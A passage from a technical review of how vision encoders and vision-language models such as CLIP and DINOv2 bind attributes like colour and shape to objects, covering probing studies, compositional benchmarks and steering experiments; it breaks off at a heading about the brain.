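Continuous outlines also seem to serve as a cue, alongside nearness and class. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) used images of two identical blobs, so that colour and shape couldn't separate them. Rotating or rearranging the patches to break up the outlines usually made probes less accurate, though they stayed far above chance. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended more strongly between neighbouring patches when an outline continued smoothly from one to the other. Disabling the five heads most sensitive to this continuity often reduced accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled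 ones, which suggests that these heads help to build the grouping signal.

### Do the networks use this information?

Huang and colleagues caution that their probes measure what a decoder can extract, which the model itself may be unable to use. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested 26 encoders by comparing whole-image vectors directly, with no trained probe. Given an image of shapes in certain positions, each encoder had to find the image with the same arrangement in different colours, and its choice was the image with the most similar vector. The best encoder, Barlow Twins, was right 44.6% of the time, DINOv2-Large 23.8% and the CLIP models about 13%. Chung and Kim give chance as 25% but also describe 13% as near chance, so the ranking is more informative than the distance from chance. The task pairs shapes with positions instead of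 colours, but it suggests that plain similarity can miss much of what a quadratic probe finds.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that DINOv2 uses information about which patches belong together. In its middle layers, attention between two patches correlated weakly (0.16 to 0.20) with the probe's same-object score. They then took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. This lowered a newly trained classifier's overlap score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing that part with its average over each true object raised the score to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased DINOv2's training loss. But the shuffled part may contain more than the grouping signal, and Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

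The clearest evidence that a network uses features bound to particular objects comes from Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They trained CLIP and DINOv2 encoders further to judge whether two objects had the same colour and shape, which both did with at least 97% accuracy. Attention mostly stayed within each object in the early layers and connected the two objects in later layers. The researchers also found separate subspaces for colour and shape in each object's tokens. When two objects differed only in colour, replacing the colour part of one object's tokens with that from another image, so that the colours matched, could change the answer from "different" to "same". This works only if the network reads each object's colour from that object's own tokens. However, the extra training rewarded this comparison, so the original encoders may have used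 the information less.

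## Why does CLIP confuse which attribute belongs to which object?

Probes can read most of the attribute-object pairings in a simple scene from CLIP's image vector, but people rarely use CLIP that way. They give it an image and some captions, and it selects the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. When two captions differ only in their pairings, such as "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle", CLIP often does little better than chance.

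### The tests that revealed the problem

Three groups measured this confusion in 2022. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions in a set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each describes one of the images. A model earns the text score for a set if it picks the right caption for each image, the image score if it picks the right image for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

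| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random similarities | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

A set has four similarities, two for right pairs and two for wrong ones. The group score requires both right pairs to have higher similarities than both wrong pairs, which happens one time in six if the similarities are random.

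A model can fall below chance by scoring one image higher with both captions. Suppose the first image has a similarity of 0.31 to its own caption and 0.30 to the other, while the second has 0.27 to its own and 0.26 to the other. The model picks the right caption for each image but picks the first image for both captions.

Winoground also covers relations, idioms and unusual scenes, so its scores don't measure binding alone. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger set of tests called ARO. Its attribution test has 28,748 cases, each a photograph with two captions like "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Chance is 50%. CLIP scored 62%, and BLIP, another model trained on images and captions, scored 88%. A "bag of words" is a description that ignores word order, so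 swapping two adjectives doesn't change it.

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, using rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. When an image showed one object, CLIP picked the right label out of five in 92% to 98% of cases. When an image showed two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included the swapped pairings "red sphere" and "yellow cube". Accuracy then fell to between 7% and 31%, depending on which combinations the images contained. Random guessing gives 20%. A model that recognised every colour and shape but none of the pairings would have to guess among the right label and the two swapped ones, and would be right about a third of the time.

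Lewis and colleagues also trained CLIP further on 14 of the 24 combinations. It then got 87% right on those, but only 0.25% on eight others. The choice of combinations probably explains why the second score is so far below chance. The eight were cubes in four colours and cylinders in the other four. If an image shows a red cube and a yellow cylinder, the swapped labels are "red cylinder" and "yellow cube", and both had been right answers during training.

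Testing CLIP with labels for single objects may be unfair, though. "Yellow cube" names the colour of one object in the image and the shape of the other, so it could reasonably match the whole scene better than "yellow sphere", which describes only one object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, raise this objection and use captions that describe both objects. CLIP still scored the correct caption higher than the one with swapped attributes in only 58% of cases for rendered solids and 50% for coloured animals, where chance is 50%.

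### Captions that are wrong without the picture

A model can reject "the open cat and the crouched door" without using the image, because people don't describe cats as open. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the wrong captions in earlier benchmarks were often less sensible and less fluent than the right ones. They used ChatGPT to write better wrong captions, which scored higher for common sense and grammar in 86% of comparisons on average.

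This objection casts doubt on high scores more than on low ones. Part of BLIP's 88% may come from recognising odd sentences, but an easy shortcut can't explain why CLIP did badly. The shortcut also doesn't work on Winoground, where each caption is right for one of the two images. A model that ignored the images would choose the same caption for both and never earn the text score. Nor does the shortcut work in the test with rendered solids, because the swapped labels there describe ordinary objects.

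CLIP-style models have improved only modestly on these tests. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) trained CLIP to fill in hidden attribute and relation words using the image, and hidden parts of the image using the caption. Chance is 50% on both ARO's attribution test and SugarCrepe's attribute questions, and the training raised CLIP's score from 62.7% to 68.5% on the first and from 70.8% to 79.1% on the second.

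Models that process image and text tokens together do much better. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a Winoground group score of 69.8% for GPT-4.1 and 10.3% for SigLIP, which, like CLIP, has separate image and text encoders. On ColorSwap, a similar benchmark that swaps colour words, GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% and SigLIP 30.3%.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the group score understates what models can do. They add up the similarities of the two right pairs and check whether the total is higher than for the two wrong pairs:

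s(image 1, caption 1) + s(image 2, caption 2) > s(image 1, caption 2) + s(image 2, caption 1)

In the example above, this gives 0.58 against 0.56, so the model passes. A general preference for one image or caption adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. By this measure, SigLIP scored 67% on Winoground and 88% on ColorSwap, and GPT-4.1 scored 91.4% and 97.4%. The test is easier this way, because chance is 50% instead of 16.7% and the scoring uses the fact that each caption belongs to a different image. Even so, SigLIP's 88% shows that its similarities contain a good deal of information about which colour belongs to which object. The group score misses this because the general preferences affect the similarities more than the colour information does.

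### Both encoders have the pairings

CLIP could fail to match images with the right captions because its vectors don't record which attribute belongs to which object, or because the image and text encoders record this differently. To distinguish these explanations, Koishigarina and colleagues trained separate linear probes on image vectors and caption vectors, with one probe for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for example, predicted the cube's colour in scenes with two objects. The test scenes contained pairs of objects that were absent from the training scenes, but each object, such as a brown cube, could appear in training with a different partner.

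| | Rendered solids | Coloured animals |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image vector | 96% | 95% |
| Probe on the caption vector | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP's choice between the right and swapped captions | 58% | 50% |

The probes chose from eight colours, so random guessing would give 12.5%. But this is too low a bar for binding. A probe that could tell which colours were in a scene of rendered solids, but not which object had which, would be right about 56% of the time. (The figure is above 50% because both solids sometimes have the same colour.)

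As a control, the researchers simulated a bag of words. They reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to identify which colours were present, a task that doesn't require linking colours to shapes. Probes on the resulting vectors scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. These scores are well below the real CLIP's but well above 56%, so an encoder can preserve pairings without being trained to do so. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that CLIP learned to bind, especially for captions.

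The image result also holds in a harder test, modelled on visual search experiments with people. The images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. CLIP itself, choosing between captions, was right about 50% of the time, as was a classifier on vectors from an untrained encoder. However, accuracy at naming the colours of particular objects fell for images from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes, while it stayed above 80% for captions.

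A small example shows how both encoders can record the pairing and still fail to match.

| | Image vector | Caption vector |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Blue square and red circle | (3, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −1) |

The first number in each vector stands for the colours and shapes, which are the same in both scenes. A probe can tell the images apart by their second number and the captions by their third. But the inner product of either image with either caption is 9, and all four vectors have the same length, so CLIP gives both captions the same score for each image.

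### Aligning the two with a matrix

In this example, moving the third number of each caption vector into second place solves the problem. The right pairs then have an inner product of 10 and the wrong pairs 8. The remedy that Koishigarina and colleagues propose, LABCLIP, does the same kind of thing with a learned matrix A:

score = image vector · (A × caption vector)

They left both encoders unchanged and trained only the matrix A, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95% for rendered solids and from 50% to 94% for coloured animals. For the solids, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75. The pairings were probably already in both sets of vectors, because a single matrix could hardly produce these results otherwise.

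The gains on photographs were smaller. LABCLIP raised CLIP's score from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribution test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Retraining all of CLIP with swapped captions gave 71% and 75% on the same two tests. LABCLIP also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming single objects from 56% to 46% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

CLIP's original training didn't align the attribute-object pairings in images with those in captions because it rewards the model for matching each image in a batch to its own caption, which seldom requires the pairings. Suppose one caption is "a black dog on a red sofa" and the others describe kitchens and beaches. The words "dog" and "sofa" are enough to find the right image, and the batch is unlikely to include "a red dog on a black sofa". Word order also matters little for this kind of task. When Yuksekgonul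 and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photograph collections, most models became only slightly worse at matching captions to images.

LABCLIP provides some support for this explanation. With rendered solids, the matrix reached 95% even without swapped captions, presumably because the captions used so few words that ordinary batches already contained confusing alternatives. With photographs, the attribution score without swapped captions was only 64%, barely above the original 63%.

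But the matrix doesn't help with new combinations of colour and shape. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on the rendered solids from 2022, with the same combinations left out, its accuracy on those combinations was 1.3%. After they mixed the data so that every combination appeared in training, its accuracy was 94.3%.

### Scenes as sums of objects

To see what the matrix has to align, Uselis and colleagues examined how CLIP builds the vector for a scene. They estimated a vector u for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it. They then measured how well the sum of two object vectors reproduces the vector f for a scene with both:

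R² = 1 − (sum of |f − u₁ − u₂|²) / (sum of |f − mean|²)

A score of 1 means the sums are exact. The researchers also tried giving an object a different vector depending on where it appeared or whether the caption mentioned it first or second.

| Scenes with two objects | R², one vector per object | R², separate vectors by position |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Coloured animals | 0.75 | 0.84 |
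| Flat shapes | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Rendered solids | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Untrained encoders scored 0.47 for both captions and animals with one vector per object, so training makes the vectors considerably more additive.

If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's should give the vector of the edited scene. Uselis and colleagues tested this with edits such as replacing a red cube with a green one, and checked whether the result was closest to the vector of the intended scene.

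| | The two original objects have nothing in common | They share a colour or shape |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 99% | 73% |
| Rendered solids | 100% | 38% |
| Flat shapes | 99% | 14% |

Object vectors taken from images of a single object worked almost as well when the objects had nothing in common, with 97% for the solids. So CLIP represents a red cube in much the same way whether it appears alone or beside something else. But the exchange worked less well when the objects shared a property, which shows that the sum is not exact, since an exact sum would allow the exchange in every case. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects interfere when they use the same directions. Smaller changes often worked better in scenes with a shared property, which fits that explanation.

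### How much of an object is just its properties?

An object vector could itself be a sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Such sums accounted for 88% of the variation between object vectors for captions. For images of animals, they accounted for 35% when each object had one vector, and 83% when it had a separate vector for each position. Position itself may account for some of this increase.

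This subtraction leaves mostly the interaction term, which preserves the pairings in captions even better than in images. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the property vectors from caption vectors, new probes identified the separate properties only 6% of the time, down from 100%, but still identified the objects 99% of the time. For images, accuracy for objects after the same subtraction was 85% in one run and fell from 88% to 73% in another. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced accuracy to 4% for captions and 1% for images.

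This helps explain why CLIP can fail to match an image with the right caption. The largest part of a caption's vector comes from its separate properties, and this part stays the same when the attributes are swapped between objects. Only the much smaller interaction terms, which depend on which properties belong to the same object, can favour the right caption, and they do so only if the image and text encoders produce similar interaction terms for the same object.

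### Why the interaction terms don't match

The encoders would be more likely to agree if each built its interaction terms by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues looked for such a rule using the small networks described earlier, which predict a scene's vector from a list of its colours and shapes. The table shows the best probe accuracy on the predicted vectors for scenes whose objects were all missing from the training data.

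| | Separate properties | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 21% |

Two methods based on decision trees did no better. A formula that multiplied together one learned vector for each property, similar to the tensor products described earlier, recovered almost none of the objects. By contrast, models trained from scratch on suitable data could learn a simple rule, so representing each scene as a single vector doesn't prevent a model from learning one.

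Suppose there are 8 colours and 100 kinds of object, which makes 800 combinations. If both encoders multiplied a colour vector by an object vector, each would need only 108 vectors, and aligning the encoders on some combinations would largely align them on the rest. But if each encoder has an unrelated interaction term for every combination, learning to match images and captions of red squares doesn't help CLIP match those of red circles. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP essentially memorises the combinations, and that its two encoders are therefore misaligned on ones they weren't trained on. LABCLIP's 1.3% on new combinations is what we would expect if they are right.

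The evidence for this account is indirect. The failure to find a simple rule may partly reflect a shortage of examples, since there were only 24 different rendered solids and 100 different objects in the captions. The account also can't explain by itself why CLIP confuses red cubes with blue ones, since its training data must have included many of both. For combinations this common, a better explanation seems to be that training didn't reward CLIP for aligning the pairings. The complexity of the code would then explain why a correction learned on some combinations doesn't spread to others.

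Probes could recover both properties and objects from the same CLIP vectors with at least 88% accuracy, so the two can coexist. Uselis and colleagues therefore reject the view, which they attribute to *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), that recognising properties and recognising objects fundamentally conflict. LABCLIP's drop in performance on ImageNet suggests that there may still be a practical trade-off when one similarity score has to serve both purposes.

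### When attributes leak in generated images

Image generators can make the same kind of mistake. Given the prompt "a red square and a blue circle", a generator may draw a blue square, an error called attribute leakage. Some generators use CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues noted in 2022 that these generators struggled with relations between objects. They speculated that another generator, Imagen, did better because it used a language model, T5, as its text encoder.

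Improving CLIP does seem to help image generators. Li, Huang and Tian report that image generation improved with their version of CLIP, which was better at matching attributes to objects. But the encoder may not be the only reason attributes leak between objects. Probes recovered nearly all the pairings from CLIP's vectors for short captions, so a generator could still mix up the colours of two objects even when the vector it receives encodes the correct pairing.

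Researchers now trust some image generators to make test data for binding. Uselis and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana 2 to create 625 images of two objects with different combinations of patterns, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. The prompt asked for exactly two objects, with each pattern only on the surface of its own object. Adding the object vectors identified the right scene out of all 625 in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% for guessing. This accuracy would be hard to reach if the generator had often put patterns on the wrong objects, but it doesn't measure how often that happened.

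## Is there one direction for red that serves every object?

If red is object-independent, a single vector should turn a square, a rose or a car red. The strongest causal evidence for such a vector comes from Savietto and colleagues, who steered VLMs with colour vectors taken from drawings of simple shapes and changed their answers about colours in photographs.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

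Each drawing showed one square, triangle, circle, pentagon, star or heart on a white background. The object was one of six colours, and each colour had a single fixed shade. Each of the 36 combinations of shape and colour appeared in 81 positions, making 2,916 drawings. Savietto and colleagues computed their averaged colour vectors from the image tokens that the language model receives, before its layers process them.

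Another way to write their steering formula is

h′ = h + (h·v_A)(v_B − v_A)

This shows that each token changes in proportion to how much of colour A it already contains. A background patch with none of that colour doesn't change, and the researchers don't have to choose how strong to make the change.

The 60 photographs included ten for each colour, and 300 trials covered every change from one colour to another. The model had to name the object's colour in one word, first without steering and then with it. Only the exact name of the new colour counted as a success, so "lime" did not count for green. The table also includes results for a test on drawings and a test on shapes in photographs.

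| What the steering changes | Source of the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in photographs | Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, in photographs | Probes, main components only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour, in photographs | Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawings | Probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawings | Probes, main components only | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
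| Colour and shape together, in drawings | Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Shape, in photographs | Probes | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Shape, in photographs | Probes, main components only | 9.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Shape, in photographs | Averages | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

The averaged colour vectors worked well in all three models, although none of the photographed objects had contributed to them. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue, but its description was otherwise fluent and accurate. A colour direction derived from squares and hearts can therefore control the colour a VLM reports for a flower. However, the formula changes every token in the image, so this tests the colour feature, not its binding to one object.

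### Why accurate probes steered badly

The probes that failed at steering were excellent classifiers. On new drawings, they detected whether a colour was present with 99.6% to 100% accuracy.

Such a probe can still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose, for example, that each token has two numbers. The first is between 4 and 16 for red tokens and between −6 and 6 for others, and the second is always 1 for red tokens and 0 for others. Because the ranges of the first number overlap, the probe with the widest margin uses only the second. The average difference between red and other tokens is (10, 1), which is 84 degrees from the probe's direction. Removing the probe's direction from a typical red token changes it from (10, 1) to (10, 0), and a later layer that relies on the first number would still treat the token as red.

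Savietto and colleagues improved the probes by assuming that colour and shape combine additively. Six colours can vary in five independent directions around their mean, and so can six shapes, so an additive code for the 36 combinations needs only ten directions. They therefore kept only the ten main components of the probe vectors for these combinations. Restricting the colour probes in a similar way helped in all three models, but only InternVL reached a high success rate.

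### The geometry of 36 coloured shapes

The test on drawings exchanged whole combinations, such as a red square for a blue triangle, so it could succeed whether or not binding is additive. To count as a success, the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square and still report a third object. Savietto and colleagues averaged the vector for a red square over positions, not over shapes, so it contains any interaction term between red and square. The success of these averaged vectors in Qwen and Gemma therefore doesn't show that binding is additive, although Savietto and colleagues suggest it does.

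They also compared the 36 vectors with one another. In an additive code where the colour and shape vectors are equally long and evenly spread, and the two sets are at right angles, two objects that share a colour or a shape have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and two that share neither have −0.2. The VLMs showed this kind of pattern. Pairs with a property in common were more similar than pairs with none, the groups were clearly separate, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared.

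This is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems. Suppose every object also has an interaction term as long as its additive part, and that these terms are as unrelated to one another as possible. The similarities shrink to 0.10 and −0.08, but the pairs still form separate groups. Clean groups could therefore appear even if half of the variation between objects came from interaction terms. (Similarity also matters for behaviour, because VLMs make more visual-search errors when the other objects have vectors close to the target's.)

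### Red as part of a circle

"Red" covers many shades, and they don't all have the same direction. Savietto and colleagues computed vectors for 100 hues, using drawings of a square in the centre of the image. The vectors formed a closed loop. Their similarity fell with distance on the colour wheel, then partly rose again at larger distances. The hues that people call green bunched together, which warped the loop. "Red" therefore corresponds to a stretch of this loop, and a vector from one shade of red can steer photographs with other shades because their directions are close.

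Savietto and colleagues leave open whether the bunching comes from the language model's vocabulary. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) suggests that human-like colour structure doesn't require training on language. The study used a survey of 2,496 people to model how humans assign colours to overlapping categories, then compared eleven image encoders with that model, controlling for ordinary colour distance. The two masked autoencoders matched the human categories best, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.47, while no other encoder exceeded 0.28. The encoders also differed in size and training data, so the training method may not be the only cause.

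A loop measured with squares can't show whether a star would trace the same one. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, made this comparison for six shapes in the features of vision networks. As the hue angle θ goes once around the colour wheel, a shape's feature vector traces a loop that we can write as

f(θ) = centre + a₁(p₁ cos θ + q₁ sin θ) + a₂(p₂ cos 2θ + q₂ sin 2θ) + …

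The vectors p₁ and q₁ define the plane of the loop's first part, and a₁ sets that part's size. The second part has its own plane and goes around twice. Together, the two parts accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation along the loop.

Their planes were nearly the same for all six shapes, with cosines of at least 0.96 (angles of no more than about 16 degrees), but the sizes differed. Going from blue to red thus moves a star and a square in roughly the same direction but by different distances. Such a code nearly passes the parallelism test, but it isn't additive, because red doesn't add the same vector to every shape, and the extra distance for one shape is an interaction term.

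Training doesn't seem to be the main source of this sharing. On a measure of how consistent the loops were across shapes, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. Raw pixels were almost perfectly consistent, because recolouring any shape changes its pixels in the same way. So a shared colour direction in an image encoder is not good evidence that the network has learned an abstract concept of red.

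Sun then trained a small network to turn the features into a six-number code that rotates in a predetermined way when the hue changes. On synthetic shapes missing from the training data, the median hue error was 3.4 degrees. It rose to 8.0 degrees for photograph regions dominated by one hue and 19.6 degrees for other regions. Random guessing would give an error of about 90 degrees. Some of the error on photographs is unavoidable because a region with several hues has no single right answer.

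Hue was harder to change than to read. Sun fitted one linear map for a 90-degree change of hue in photographs and tested whether the altered features affected later processing as a real recolouring would. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no improvement over unaltered features. Across four networks, the scores were 0.59 to 0.71 at the earliest of four depths and 0.10 to 0.46 at the third. A linear map is more flexible than a single direction, so the low scores count against a simple shared colour change in the deeper layers. A test with synthetic shapes gave a similar result. Maps worked on a shape left out of the fitting in all four cases in the middle of a network, but in only two of four deeper in.

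The steering results for VLMs look better partly because the test was easier. Savietto and colleagues required only that the model give the right colour word, while Sun required the altered features to reproduce the full effect of recolouring the image.

### Why generalising to new combinations favours a sum

Colour directions might start out shared across objects because of the pixels. By the theorem mentioned earlier, from Uselis and colleagues' paper on compositional generalization, networks that handle new combinations well should keep them shared, because reliable transfer requires an additive code in which different properties lie at right angles.

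The theorem applies to a fixed encoder that gives each combination of properties one vector. Each property has two values and its own linear probe, trained by gradient descent with a standard classification loss on only some of the combinations. With two colours and two shapes, the training set can be any three of the four objects. With k properties, it can be any 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single property.

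Uselis and colleagues require the probes to classify every combination correctly, including those missing from training. They also require stability, meaning probes trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every input.

The case with two colours and two shapes shows why these requirements lead to such a code. When a linear probe can separate its training examples, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. We can scale the colour probe's scores so that the examples closest to this boundary score 1 for red and −1 for blue. If the training set contains the red square, the red circle and the blue square, the blue square is the only blue example, so it must be among the closest and score −1. If the blue circle replaces the blue square, it scores −1 for the same reason. Stability means that both training sets produce the same probe, so both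 blue objects score −1 on it. Likewise, both red objects score 1. The colour score therefore doesn't depend on shape, and by the same argument the shape score doesn't depend on colour.

The widest-margin boundary is also at right angles to the shortest line between the two classes. When the blue square is the only blue example, this line runs from it to a point somewhere between the red square and the red circle. Unless that point is the red square itself, the shape score moves toward circle along the line. When the red square is the only red example, the shortest line runs to it from a point between the blue square and the blue circle, so the shape score moves toward square or stays the same. But the probe is the same in both cases, so the two lines must have the same direction and length. This is possible only if neither line changes the shape score, which means that both run from the blue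 square to the red square.

The same argument gives the same blue-to-red vector for circles, so the code is additive. This vector is at right angles to the direction for shape, because adding it leaves the shape score unchanged.

The miniature table from the start of the report shows what goes wrong when colour and shape interact. In the additive row, the four objects form a rectangle, and probes trained on any three of them find the same boundaries. In the row with the interaction term, a shape probe trained on the red square, blue square and red circle classifies an object as square when 3y − x exceeds 4. The held-out blue circle, at (2, 3), scores 7, so the probe misclassifies it as a square. The colour probes classify all four objects correctly, but their boundaries tilt by up to 18 degrees depending on which three objects they were trained on.

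The theorem depends on stability, which is a strong assumption. Uselis and colleagues construct codes in which linear probes classify every combination perfectly, although the additive part accounts for as little as 0.32 of the variation. Linear probes can therefore succeed without a shared direction if they are allowed to differ between training sets. Real encoders also fall short of perfect generalisation, so the theorem shows what an ideal encoder must do but not how close existing ones come.

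### How close real encoders come

Before this theorem, Trager and colleagues had reported additive structure in vision-language models (2023), and Berasi and colleagues had looked for it in image vectors (2025).

Uselis and colleagues found additive scores of 0.4 to 0.6 for trained encoders and 0.12 to 0.42 for untrained ones. One of their image collections contained 68 rendered animals and other characters against 64 backgrounds, in three sizes and three textures. Before calculating the scores, the researchers kept only the part of each vector that their probes used and rescaled it so that it varied equally in every direction.

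Without rescaling, one strong property can dominate the score. In an invented example with two properties, the vectors contained no information about the second property, yet the additive score was 0.991. Rescaling lowered it to 0.564. That is still within the range for real encoders, so we can't infer from an overall score of about 0.5 how well any one property, such as colour, fits the sum.

The directions for different properties were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would average about 0.03, so the properties still overlap somewhat.

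Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations missing from training. The probes were more accurate for encoders with higher additive scores, and this correlation remained when they varied the share of training combinations from 0.1% to 99.9%. This fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that additivity causes encoders to generalise better, since an encoder with better features overall could score well on both.

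They also tested more natural images, each described by an adjective and a noun. The 3,243 images covered the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, with many combinations missing. The additive score again rose with accuracy. But in one encoder, SigLIP 2, it ranged from above 0.75 for some images to below 0.10 for others. Some low-scoring images seemed to be mislabeled, but the encoder classified other low-scoring images correctly. A shared direction may therefore describe some natural objects much better than others.

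### What averaging can hide

Averaging over objects can hide how much the change from blue to red differs between them. Suppose the change for each object is the sum of a shared vector and an equally long vector specific to that object, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. The changes for any two objects are then 60 degrees apart. But the average over six objects is only 40 degrees from the change for any of those six, and 49 degrees from the change for a seventh.

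Savietto and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing their vectors on photographs of new objects. But even a vector 49 degrees off might produce the right answer, because it only has to make "blue" more likely than the other answers. So the high success rates are compatible with a large object-specific part. With only 60 photographs, it is also hard to tell whether the failures are random or concentrated in particular kinds of object.

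Colour may be an unusually favourable case, so a shared direction for red doesn't imply a shared direction for every property. When Savietto and colleagues tried to change shapes in photographs, averaged vectors succeeded in only 19.7% of trials in Qwen and 25.8% in Gemma. In Qwen, the change worked 86% of the time when the original shape was a star, but 1% of the time when it was a square or circle. They suggest that a drawn square is too unlike the many natural things with a square shape, whereas drawn and natural colours have more in common.

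Igali and Shamoi trained separate probes for the main object's colour and the background's colour on 7,744 photographs. In encoders trained with captions, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object's colour. In masked autoencoders, the difference was at most 2 points. Encoders trained with captions therefore seem to make the main object's colour easier to read, but the comparison doesn't show whether red has the same direction in the object and the background.

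### Holding out whole kinds of object

Uselis and colleagues held out combinations, so a probe's training data might lack a particular animal against a particular background but could include that animal elsewhere. Sun went further by holding out whole shapes. A stricter test would hold out whole categories of natural objects, for instance by measuring the change from blue to red on vehicles, tools and furniture, then testing it on fruit, animals and clothing.

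The images should show the same objects in different colours, with every category appearing equally often in every colour, so that colour doesn't predict category. Researchers could then measure how the encoder's activations change from blue to red in each category, and test that change on every other category without averaging across categories. For each pair, they would report the angle between the two changes, the accuracy of a probe trained on one category and tested on the other, and the success of steering one category with the other's change. The tested category's own change would give the best result to expect, and random vectors and an untrained encoder would provide baselines.

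The steering test should compare the altered features with those of the recoloured image and check the effect on later layers. Sun found that a random rotation of the features scored best on a common geometric measure at 15 of 42 places in the networks, but could make the later results worse than no change. The model should still name the object correctly, and the colours of neighbouring objects should stay the same.

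If a colour change measured on cars works as well on apples as one measured on apples, red is object-independent for practical purposes. If it has the right direction but the wrong length, natural objects behave like Sun's shapes. If colour changes transfer from apples to pears but not to cars, the network has several directions for red, each shared by a family of similar objects.

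## When is a property mixed up with the object that has it?

If a network has several directions for red, it should represent colour differently for different kinds of object. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, found this difference in five convolutional networks, which belong to an older family of image models that scan a picture with small filters instead of using attention.

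They rendered 50 everyday objects, such as a top hat and a necklace, in 12 hues with the same average brightness and saturation. They also made plain silhouettes of the objects, and a set of bars that differed only in orientation. For each object, they correlated a layer's activations for every pair of hues, which gave 66 numbers measuring how similar the hues are in that layer. They then correlated these lists between objects and averaged the results over all 1,225 pairs of objects. An average of 1 would mean that the hues have the same pattern of similarities for every object.

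In the first layer, the average was above 0.98 in all five networks. It fell substantially in later layers for the detailed objects, the silhouettes and the bars. The bars were all the same size and belonged to no category, so differences in area or category can't fully explain the decline. A fading colour signal can't fully explain it either, because untrained networks represented colour more weakly than trained ones, yet their average fell much less. Training a network to recognise objects therefore seems to cause most of the mixing.

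This method compares distances between colours and not directions, as a small invented example shows.

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Circle | (0, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 9) |
| Star | (5, 0) | (8, 0) | (9, 0) |

The square and the circle have the same distances between colours, so those distances correlate perfectly, even though their changes from red to blue are at right angles to each other. The square and the star correlate at only 0.14, because orange is close to red for one and close to blue for the other. But the change from red to blue is (4, 0) for both, so a steering vector from squares would work perfectly on stars. Taylor and Xu's result therefore shows that the arrangement of hues depends on the object, but it doesn't rule out a shared direction from red to blue.

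Taylor and Xu suggest that mixing colour with form could solve the binding problem without a separate step. This is possible in principle, and in CLIP the interaction terms preserve the pairings. But each of Taylor and Xu's images contained only one object, so no colour could be matched to the wrong object.

### Is the brain different?

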